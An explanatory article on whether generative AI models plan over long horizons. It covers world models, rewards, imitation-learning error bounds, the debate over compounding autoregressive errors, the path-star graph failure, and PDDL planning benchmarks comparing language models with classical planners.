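# Do generative AI models plan and strategise over long horizons, and what does learning from outcomes add?

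## What planning is, and how writing a plan differs from judging one

Planning means choosing actions ahead of time by considering what they would lead to. It has been a branch of artificial intelligence for more than half a century. For most of that time, a planner was a purpose-built program. An engineer described the possible actions and their effects, and the program looked for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, were instead built to continue pieces of text. But the text people write includes many plans, and a language model will produce one for moving house, opening a bakery or repairing a pump, usually in a sensible order and in good prose.

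Whether such a plan would work is a separate question. When models only answered questions, a person could reject a bad plan before acting on it. Developers now connect models to browsers, databases and programming tools, so what the model writes takes effect directly. These systems are called *agents*, and an agent that follows a bad plan may, for example, book the wrong flight.

### A van with two routes

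A simple delivery problem illustrates most of the vocabulary of planning. A van is at a depot with a parcel for a customer across the river. This situation, including everything that affects what can happen next, is a *state*. An *action* is something the driver can do that may change the state, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the present state to a goal. The *outcome* is what actually happens when someone carries out the actions.

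Route A crosses a bridge and takes 40 minutes, or 100 if the bridge is closed, which has a probability of 0.3. Route B always takes 55 minutes. The closure is a *contingency*, an event that might happen and would change which action is best.

Producing a plan and evaluating it are different jobs, even in this example, where the evaluation takes one line. "Take the bridge" is a plausible plan. It reaches the goal by the shorter route, which is also the faster one on seven days in ten, and a fluent writer could defend it at length using only true statements. But it is the worse of the two routes, and the only way to find that out is to weigh the outcomes. The bridge takes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58 minutes on average, against 55 for route B.

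The driver can do better than either option by phoning ahead, which takes 2 minutes, then taking A if the bridge is open and B if it is not. The average falls to 2 + 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 55, or 46.5 minutes.

| | Bridge open (0.7) | Bridge closed (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always route A | 40 | 100 | 58 |
| Always route B | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Phone, then choose | 42 | 57 | 46.5 |

The turns in this third option depend on the answer to the call, so nobody can list them in advance. The option is a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation that may arise. (In games against opponents, the usual word is strategy.) The call doesn't move the van and is useful only for what the driver learns from it, so someone listing the steps of a delivery could easily leave it out.

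The phone rule is never the fastest choice on any single day. When the bridge is open, the driver would have saved the two minutes by driving straight there, and when it is closed, by setting off at once on route B. Anyone who reviewed the trips one at a time, knowing how each had turned out, would find a mistake every morning. The rule is fastest only on average, which is what matters to a driver who cannot see the bridge from the depot.

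Evaluating the options required two things that the plans do not contain. One is a *world model*, a representation that predicts the next situation from the present one and an action. In this example, it consists of the travel times and the chance of a closure. If the planner's world model is wrong, correct arithmetic still gives a bad answer. A driver who believed that the bridge closed only one day in ten would put route A at 46 minutes, prefer it to B, and lose three minutes a day on average without knowing it. The two routes take equally long on average when the closure probability is 0.25. The phone rule, which makes the plan conditional, requires the planner to know far less about the bridge, because it beats both fixed routes at any closure probability between about 0.04 and 0.87.

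The other ingredient is a *reward*, a number that scores an outcome and that a learning algorithm is designed to increase. Which plan is best depends on how the reward is defined. If the measure is minutes, the reward is minus the travel time, and route B is second best. If the customer cares only whether the parcel arrives within 50 minutes, route B fails every time, while route A and the phone rule are equally good, each succeeding on 70% of days.

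A *value function* estimates the total future reward expected from a situation. For a driver who follows the phone rule, being at the depot is worth −46.5 before the call, −40 after good news and −55 after bad news. A planner who has these estimates can compare the situations one step ahead without following every branch to its end. This saves little work for the van, whose *horizon* is short. The horizon is the number of dependent steps, or the length of time, between a decision and the result used to judge it. A software project or a year of running a shop has hundreds of such steps, too many for anyone to draw up the whole table.

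### What a language model learns from text

A language model starts out with none of this built in. Developers first train it only to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. Raschka (2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate". The result, called the *loss*, is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program averages the loss over all the tokens in the text and adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce that average.

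OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka adds a caution that matters for planning: the average loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, although the two have tracked each other surprisingly well.

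When a web page recommends the bridge, the procedure penalises the model for failing to predict the words of the recommendation. The penalty is the same whether the bridge was open or closed that day, because training compares the model's guess with what somebody wrote. What happened on the road affects training only if somebody wrote that down too.

The training text is mostly web pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose data and training stages are all public, and whose first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. According to *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that reused that collection, about 76% of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, roughly 14% from scientific PDFs and 7% from program code. To find out what such an archive holds, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted web pages into 24 formats, one of which is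 the tutorial, which includes cooking recipes.

A recipe is one of the clearest examples of a plan in ordinary writing. It has a goal, ordered actions and sometimes a contingency (cover with foil if the top browns too fast), but it doesn't record what happened when people followed it. Other text records some outcomes of plans, including reviews, accident reports and forum threads where someone says that a fix worked. But these reports are usually separate from the plans, and people seldom write down what would have happened if they had taken the steps they decided against.

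Agent developers have run into this gap. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes text collections as rich in tutorials, instructions and multi-step procedures, but calls long records of acting and getting results back "extremely scarce". The team therefore made such records, partly by rewriting tutorials as dialogues between a user and an agent with tools, and partly by running programs and recording what they returned. To teach planning, it took finished records, generated several alternative actions at each step, and trained the model to reason about which one to choose.

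The claim of scarcity is the LongCat team's own judgement. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) offers something closer to a test. Its developers first trained their model on hard standalone reasoning problems, but it did much worse as an agent than a comparable model from another company, even after both had received the same introductory agent training. Adding records of tool use to the early training closed much of the gap, so the records taught the model something that skill at reasoning had not supplied. A model trained with those records also learned more steadily, and reached a higher level, when its developers went on to train it on checkable results.

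Copying experts does not fill the gap either. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that learns to book flights from demonstrations of successful bookings. The agent sees what an expert did on each page. It never sees the error message that follows an invalid date, because the expert did not enter one, and when it makes a mistake it lands on a page unlike any in its training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had the model try alternative actions at each point in the demonstrations and recorded the page that followed. The model then learned to predict those pages through ordinary next-token training. Across eight test environments, this worked better than imitation alone. Next-token training can therefore teach consequences, at least those one step away, once the training text includes them.

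### Where outcomes can enter

Information about outcomes can reach a language model at three points, and much confusion about whether models "can plan" comes from treating these points as the same.

A model can reason about *imagined* outcomes before it answers. For example, it can write out what would happen on each route if the bridge were closed, and then compare the routes. This is easy, and nobody has to drive them. But the imagined outcomes come from the same world model as the plan. A model that has learned to treat bridge closures as rare will still do so after reasoning for longer. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier findings that models often failed to improve their answers when they revised them without outside feedback.

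Outcomes may also be *observed* and kept in the context, the text the model takes as input when it produces the next token. The phone call is an example, but a model cannot place the call by itself. On its own, it has no memory between one request and the next, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and it can only output an instruction to use a tool. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The agent's policy therefore depends on both the weights and the harness, and the same model can behave very differently in two different harnesses.

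*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, describes two early methods of this sort. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions and their observed results, so the model can revise its plan midway. Reflexion has the model describe its failures in writing and keeps the text for the next attempt. Neither method changes the model's weights, so what the model has learned is lost when the context is cleared, unless the harness stores it and adds it back.

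Observations can also mislead an agent. A website may appear to accept a form without indicating that one of the fields was wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's final message that a flight is booked from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Finally, developers can use outcomes to *change the weights*. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, a program runs the agent through many attempts, scores the results and adjusts the model so that the actions behind high scores become more likely. A model trained on thousands of deliveries might learn to phone ahead routinely without anyone explaining why, and the habit would outlast any one conversation. This training takes many attempts, because a few can mislead. A driver who tries route A on five mornings has about a 17% chance of never meeting a closure,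 and would then conclude that it takes 40 minutes. The LongCat team built more than 10,000 artificial environments for its own model and ran up to 32,000 copies at once. A score isn't always necessary, since the method of Zhang and colleagues changes the weights using only the pages that came next.

Tasks used to study planning can rely on outcomes in different ways. A puzzle that a model must solve in one reply, with no chance to try anything, depends on imagined outcomes. A game whose rules the player has to discover depends on observed outcomes. A simulated business that runs for months does too, but its results also depend on how the harness keeps notes. Programs that learned board games by playing against themselves show the effect of using outcomes to update the weights, though the strongest of them also look ahead before they move.

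The separation is harder to keep with current language models because most have been through some reinforcement learning before anyone tests them. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 first on text prediction, then on worked examples, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on results that can be checked. A puzzle given to the finished model therefore tests how it reasons about imagined outcomes after real outcomes have already shaped it. Isolating what the real outcomes added requires comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning, which few companies allow outsiders to do. Success in one setting also does not guarantee success in another. A model may work out the 46.5 minutes correctly on paper but send the van to the bridge without phoning when it is running the deliveries.

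## Theoretical arguments that text prediction cannot plan, and the replies

Some researchers argue on theoretical grounds that a program trained to predict text cannot plan reliably, however large it is. They give different reasons, so a reply that answers one argument may not answer another.

### Errors that multiply

Language models are *autoregressive*: they produce one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a 2023 debate that this dooms them. His argument assumes that each token has a small probability e of taking the answer off every correct path, with no way back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the example of a 1% error rate, at which an answer of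 200 tokens has about an 86% chance of containing a mistake. LeCun was still telling a New York University seminar in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The same algebra gives the horizon, the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and mistakes go uncorrected, a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. Setting this equal to the chosen success rate s gives H = ln(s) / ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to analyse long tasks.

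| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Sinha and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from LeCun. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. LeCun is right that a model with an error rate above zero will eventually fail if the task is long enough, but the algebra doesn't establish how long that is.

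The formula also assumes that errors are permanent and that their probability stays the same whatever came before. LeCun called this second assumption, independence, a strong one in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. A contributor to *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model reasoning in writing can correct a wrong answer it has written, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. If a model errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1% and its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Some errors can't be corrected, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the two assumptions as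 something to test on real systems.

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a task that requires no planning. Each model received a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the prompt named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

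So accuracy per step must have fallen during the task. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' history. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the lower accuracy was at that turn. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation, since a column of bad sums is likely to continue with another bad sum. Larger models were just as susceptible. LeCun's formula is too optimistic for these models, because one error makes the next more likely.

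Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, however, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the text towards getting the answer right, or they may benefit from a format that drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so they reason afresh each time. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, which supports the format explanation without excluding the other. Telling models to check their answers did not fully remove the effect of earlier errors.

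The team also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that had to answer directly could not get past six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, reached 432. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These are models from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than running a project, where there are many possible actions and a bad one may go unnoticed. However, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one of online shopping.

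*LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, includes planning in what it tests. It has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, each with a short statement and a checkable answer. Leading models can handle each step on its own, but solving a problem takes many interdependent steps, which can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens. At release GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Low scores like these don't establish why the models failed. A model that got each of a hundred independent steps right 97.7% of the time would also score about 9.8%, even if it never chose a bad plan. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* fits this kind of curve, in which accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps, to reasoning tasks of 5 to 50 steps and calls it a useful approximation. But bad choices and careless execution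 can both produce such a curve.

### Copying an expert

In *imitation learning*, a program learns from records of what an expert did. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the losses of such a copier can grow with the square of the horizon, because after its first mistake the copier, like the flight-booking agent, is in a situation that the expert's records do not cover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. Suppose a task has H steps, and the copier errs with probability ε at each step until its first error, then gets every remaining step wrong. A first error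 at step t has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and results in H − t + 1 wrong steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most εH² steps. With ε = 0.001, the copier gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong in a task of 100 and 18.8 in a task of 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The remedy is to get expert advice about the situations the copier reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method for this called DAgger. The copier acts, an expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the copier trains again with those answers added to its data. The extra loss is then roughly uεH, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if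 the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. If one mistake ruins everything, u is about as large as H, and the loss again grows with the square of the horizon. LeCun's argument also depends on whether errors can be undone.

Even without a live expert, a copier can under some conditions avoid error that grows with the square of the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, which is used to train language models. It considered the probability that the copier gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, whereas the older analysis counted errors step by step. It found that the number of demonstrations required need not depend on the horizon, provided that the total reward stays within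 a fixed range and the learner's possible policies are not too complex. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between copier and expert did not widen as the task got longer.

Their main analysis also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that error again grows with length. In the worst case, any training method that adds up a loss token by token falls short of the best model available by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Dropping the assumption is more realistic, since a language model of limited size surely cannot represent everyone who has ever written on the web. Error can grow even faster in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are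 Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which an imitator's small error grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a fault, already known from earlier work, that would remain even in a model that predicted the expert perfectly. In the delivery van example, suppose all the recorded drivers had heard on the radio whether the bridge was open, and crossed it only when it was. A model trained on their trips correctly learns that "took the bridge" is always followed by "arrived in 40 minutes". Someone then puts the model in charge of a van with no radio. It picks the bridge with probability 0.7, as the recorded drivers did, and then predicts with certainty that the trip will take 40 minutes. But the model chose without knowing whether the bridge was open, so its choice is no evidence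 that it is.

Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The experts' actions are evidence about the hidden state of the bridge because that state influenced what the experts did. The model wrongly treats its own actions as evidence too. The correct calculation treats the model's action as an *intervention*, imposed from outside, which leaves the probability of a closure at 0.3.

Their simulation of five slot machines shows how this can prevent learning. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that counted its own past choices as expert choices settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs of 20 rounds. One that treated them as interventions ended up on the best machine in all three. An expert's choice of a machine multiplies the odds that it is the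 best by six (0.6 / 0.1), while a failure to pay divides them by three (0.75 / 0.25). So each time the first imitator plays a machine and loses, it doubles its estimate of the odds that the machine is the best.

How much this matters depends on what the model can observe. If the prompt includes the traffic news, the model has the information the experts had, and the effect disappears. Ortega and colleagues see no general way to remove the effect using recorded demonstrations alone when the observations are ambiguous. Their remedy, like DAgger, needs a live expert to say what the expert would have done in the learner's place.

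*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related fault in models used to produce a successful sequence of actions. In records of amateur chess, most queen sacrifices may be blunders. A model trained on these records can correctly predict that a player who sacrifices the queen will probably lose, and so avoid the move even when a strong player would make it and win.

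Some records include both what a person did to find something out and what they learned. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a learner can pick up a method of experimenting from such records. In their simplest experiment, five variables affected one another in ways that changed from episode to episode. An expert set each variable in turn, watched the others, and then made the change that would most increase a target variable. The learner was trained only to imitate these records, in which variable D never influenced variable E. The researchers then let it act for itself in systems where D was the main influence on E. It discovered the link through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than those of simple rules, such as repeating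 whichever action had gone with the highest target value.

The team then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on text prediction. The model had to work out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of those features. Chinchilla could handle cases where the third determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

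The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because their experts differ. The expert of Ortega and colleagues knows the answer before the record begins, while the expert in Lampinen's simplest experiment has to discover it during the record, so the learner sees everything the decision was based on. The web has text of both kinds, such as recommendations given without reasons and repair logs that include them ("changed the cable, still no picture, so it must be the port"). Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that reading is as good as acting. Their systems were small, with few possible experiments, and the learner had to be able to experiment during testing.

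### A first step that depends on the last

Bachmann and Nagarajan regard compounding error as the lesser problem. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has learned a good plan but sometimes makes mistakes carrying it out, and a checking program might catch them. They asked whether next-token training can fail to teach the right step at all, and built a very simple task where it does fail.

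Their *path-star graph* has a central starting point with several separate paths leading out from it. For example, one such graph has two paths, 7→2→9→4 and 7→5→1→8. The model receives the six links in random order, together with the start (7) and the goal (4), and must output 7, 2, 9, 4. Finding the path backwards from the goal is trivial, because the only link to 4 comes from 9, the only link to 9 comes from 2, and 2 is next to the start. Going forwards, the only real decision is whether to begin with 2 or 5, and that depends on where each path ends.

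During training, the model always receives the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, an arrangement called *teacher forcing*. Given "7, 2", it can predict 9 by finding the link that starts with 2, without using the goal. The same trick works for every token after the first decision, so the model soon gets those tokens right and learns nothing more from them. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

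The model can then learn to look ahead only from the first decision, which provides almost no guidance. Tracing the path back from the goal takes several look-ups in a row, and the model does no better than chance unless all of them are right, so training cannot reward partial progress. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). Parity is known to be hard to learn by gradual improvement because overlooking a single digit makes the answer no better than a guess.

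The experimental results matched this account's predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs. The models included a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a quite different architecture. They fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape with d paths, they were right about one time in d, the same as guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, wherever it led.

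Changing the training can fix the failure. Even small models trained from scratch learned the task when the researchers had them output the path in reverse. Replacing the revealed part of the answer with meaningless tokens, to prevent the cheat, worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models could no longer fit even the training data. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the usual order but inserts a later piece of the path into the training text as a subgoal. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds a second training target, the order in which upcoming tokens will appear. On graphs with five paths of length five, this was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy, and models trained to predict four tokens ahead failed.

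The same networks can represent the solution and learn it from differently arranged data, so the task exposes a fault in the usual training method. It is less clear how often ordinary text presents the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that novels do, because an author must settle the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. Their models also had to give the answer without writing any intermediate steps. A model that first writes "4, from 9, from 2, from 7" can then predict the hard token easily.

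Bachmann and Nagarajan also say that no checking program could correct for this kind of failure. That is too strong for the task itself, because with five paths, guessing at random and checking the endpoint would find the right one in five attempts on average. The claim is much more reasonable for long plans. If a task had ten such blind decisions in a row, and only the finished result could reveal a mistake, it would take nearly ten million attempts on average.

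### How much computation a plan takes

Even a perfectly trained model can do only a limited amount of computation before it answers. In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that planning is *PSPACE-complete* when problems are written in a standard formal language of true-or-false facts and actions that change them. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially (as some fixed power of the problem's size), however long it takes. "Complete" means that planning is as hard as anything in the class. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. Planning is hard partly because 20 facts allow about a million states, and a plan may have to pass through most of them. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves.

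This result applies equally to people, conventional planning programs and language models, so it cannot show that language models are worse at planning than the others. It also describes the worst case, and many planning problems, including the van's, are easy.

Nearly all language models use the *transformer*, a network design that runs its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence, because a longer input adds only parallel computation. If a problem needs a thousand steps that each depend on the one before, and has no shortcut, a network with a hundred layers cannot solve it in a single pass.

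Written reasoning removes that restriction. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning gets a thousand passes and can keep intermediate results in the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Feng and colleagues that transformers can compute more when they reason this way. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a polynomial number of reasoning tokens is enough, in principle, for any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The hardest planning problems may still need impractically long reasoning, just as they may take any other program impractically long to solve.

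Proofs of this kind can show that a certain sort of system will fail on some instances of a problem, however much training it gets. They are little help in predicting how it will do on the instances people care about, or whether training will find a solution that the network could represent. Training did not find one on the path-star graph. The running totals of Sinha and colleagues are a similar case. Without written reasoning, models stopped at six. The fixed number of layers doesn't obviously explain this, because a computer can add many numbers in parallel.

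The proofs also describe simpler systems than the ones in use. The imitation results cover models trained only to copy, but most current models have also had reinforcement learning. An agent's harness may let it check a result and try again, or pass a formal problem to a conventional planning program. When it uses such a program, the transformer's limits matter much less than whether the model has described the problem correctly.

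## Tests in which every plan can be checked

Researchers can measure how well finished models plan by giving them problems written in a formal language. A short program can then check each plan, so nobody has to judge it. Language models did very badly on such tests until late 2024. On some of these tests, the best models now do about as well as the specialised programs that planning researchers have developed over decades.

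### How a formal planning problem works

Most of these tests use the *Planning Domain Definition Language* (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A problem consists of two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts that can be true and the actions that can change them. The task file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. In PDDL, driving looks roughly like this:

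```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?a ?b - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?a) (connected ?a ?b))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?b) (not (at ?t ?a))))
```

An action's *precondition* is what must be true before the action. To drive truck t from city a to city b, the truck must be in a and a road must connect a to b. The *effect* is what the action changes. After the drive, the truck is in b and no longer in a. Any fact not listed in the effect stays the same, so a package on board is still on board after the drive.

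A *validator* starts from the initial facts and works through the plan one action at a time. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) lists the three checks: the actions must be correctly written, each action's preconditions must hold when its turn comes, and the goal must hold at the end. The plan "load, drive, unload" passes, but "drive, unload" fails at the second action because the package is still in Paris. One impossible action makes the whole plan fail, even if the plan has 500 actions.

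Finding a plan is much harder than checking one, because each step may have dozens of possible actions. *Classical planners* find plans by searching. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, describe how a widely used one, Fast Downward, searches. It keeps a record of the states it can reach and looks first at those that seem closest to the goal. It can estimate that distance by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions never make a fact false. It can also count the *landmarks* still missing, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, such as the package being in the truck. Once it has a plan, it uses any remaining time to look for a shorter one.

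Such a planner doesn't use the meanings of names like "truck", so its search would be the same if someone renamed every truck, city and action with random letters. Any plan it returns will work, but it may run out of time or memory before it finds one.

### Blocksworld and its disguise

The best-known test problem is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges lettered blocks into given stacks. The arm has four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, around it. In their *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), neither GPT-3 nor BLOOM, an open model of the same period, solved any five-block problems. People in a preliminary trial had a success rate of 78%.

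Larger models improved slowly. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten of them on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. No model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same 600 problems by changing the names.

That gap was the main evidence for the team's view that language models plan by *approximate retrieval*, reproducing plans that resemble ones in their training text. A program that reasoned from the preconditions and effects would not need the familiar names. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems when the prompt included a key translating the new names back into the old ones. This was close to a test of whether the disguise simply made the text harder to follow, as it would for a person.

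OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it and found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones, and 37.3% when they replaced the names with random strings. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found a similar gap on a set of delivery problems called Logistics, where the model solved 94% of the ordinary versions and 52% of the disguised ones. The model still did much better with the ordinary names, but retrieval of familiar plans could no longer explain all of its success.

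The model solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps, mostly those needing fewer than 28. The researchers also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model identified only 27 of these as impossible and produced a full plan for 54 of the others. It took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem and cost $42 per hundred, while Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

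By early 2025, the best models did reasonably well outside Blocksworld too. Goebel and Zips gave nine of them 93 problems from past planning competitions. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward solved all but two. The models did well at moving blocks and running lifts, and badly at mixing drinks with one robot hand or tidying a cluttered house. Goebel and Zips could not tell how much of the success was recall, because the problems had been public for years.

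### New tasks at competition difficulty

Corrêa and colleagues avoided that problem by generating 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. The biggest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. VAL, the standard validation program, checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

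In the study's updated results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026, solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding good plans within a time limit, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA, an older planner that earlier studies had often used for comparison. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues attribute most of GPT-5's improvement over the earlier GPT models to its training for reasoning. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways.

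They then replaced every name with a random string. The planners' scores stayed the same, as expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 231, GPT-5's to 152 and GPT-4.1's to zero.

| Tasks solved, out of 45 | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches, with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
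| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **All 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

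Gemini's overall lead comes from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. In both, the same short routine repeats many times, and a solver that has found the routine can write out the plan without much search. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Rovers and Sokoban are the models' weakest domains relative to the planner. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so a move that looks like progress can make the goal unreachable. The comparison also depends on the choice of planner. The best of the study's three classical planners in each domain would together have solved 253 tasks. The best language model seems to have been level with good planners, but not better than them.

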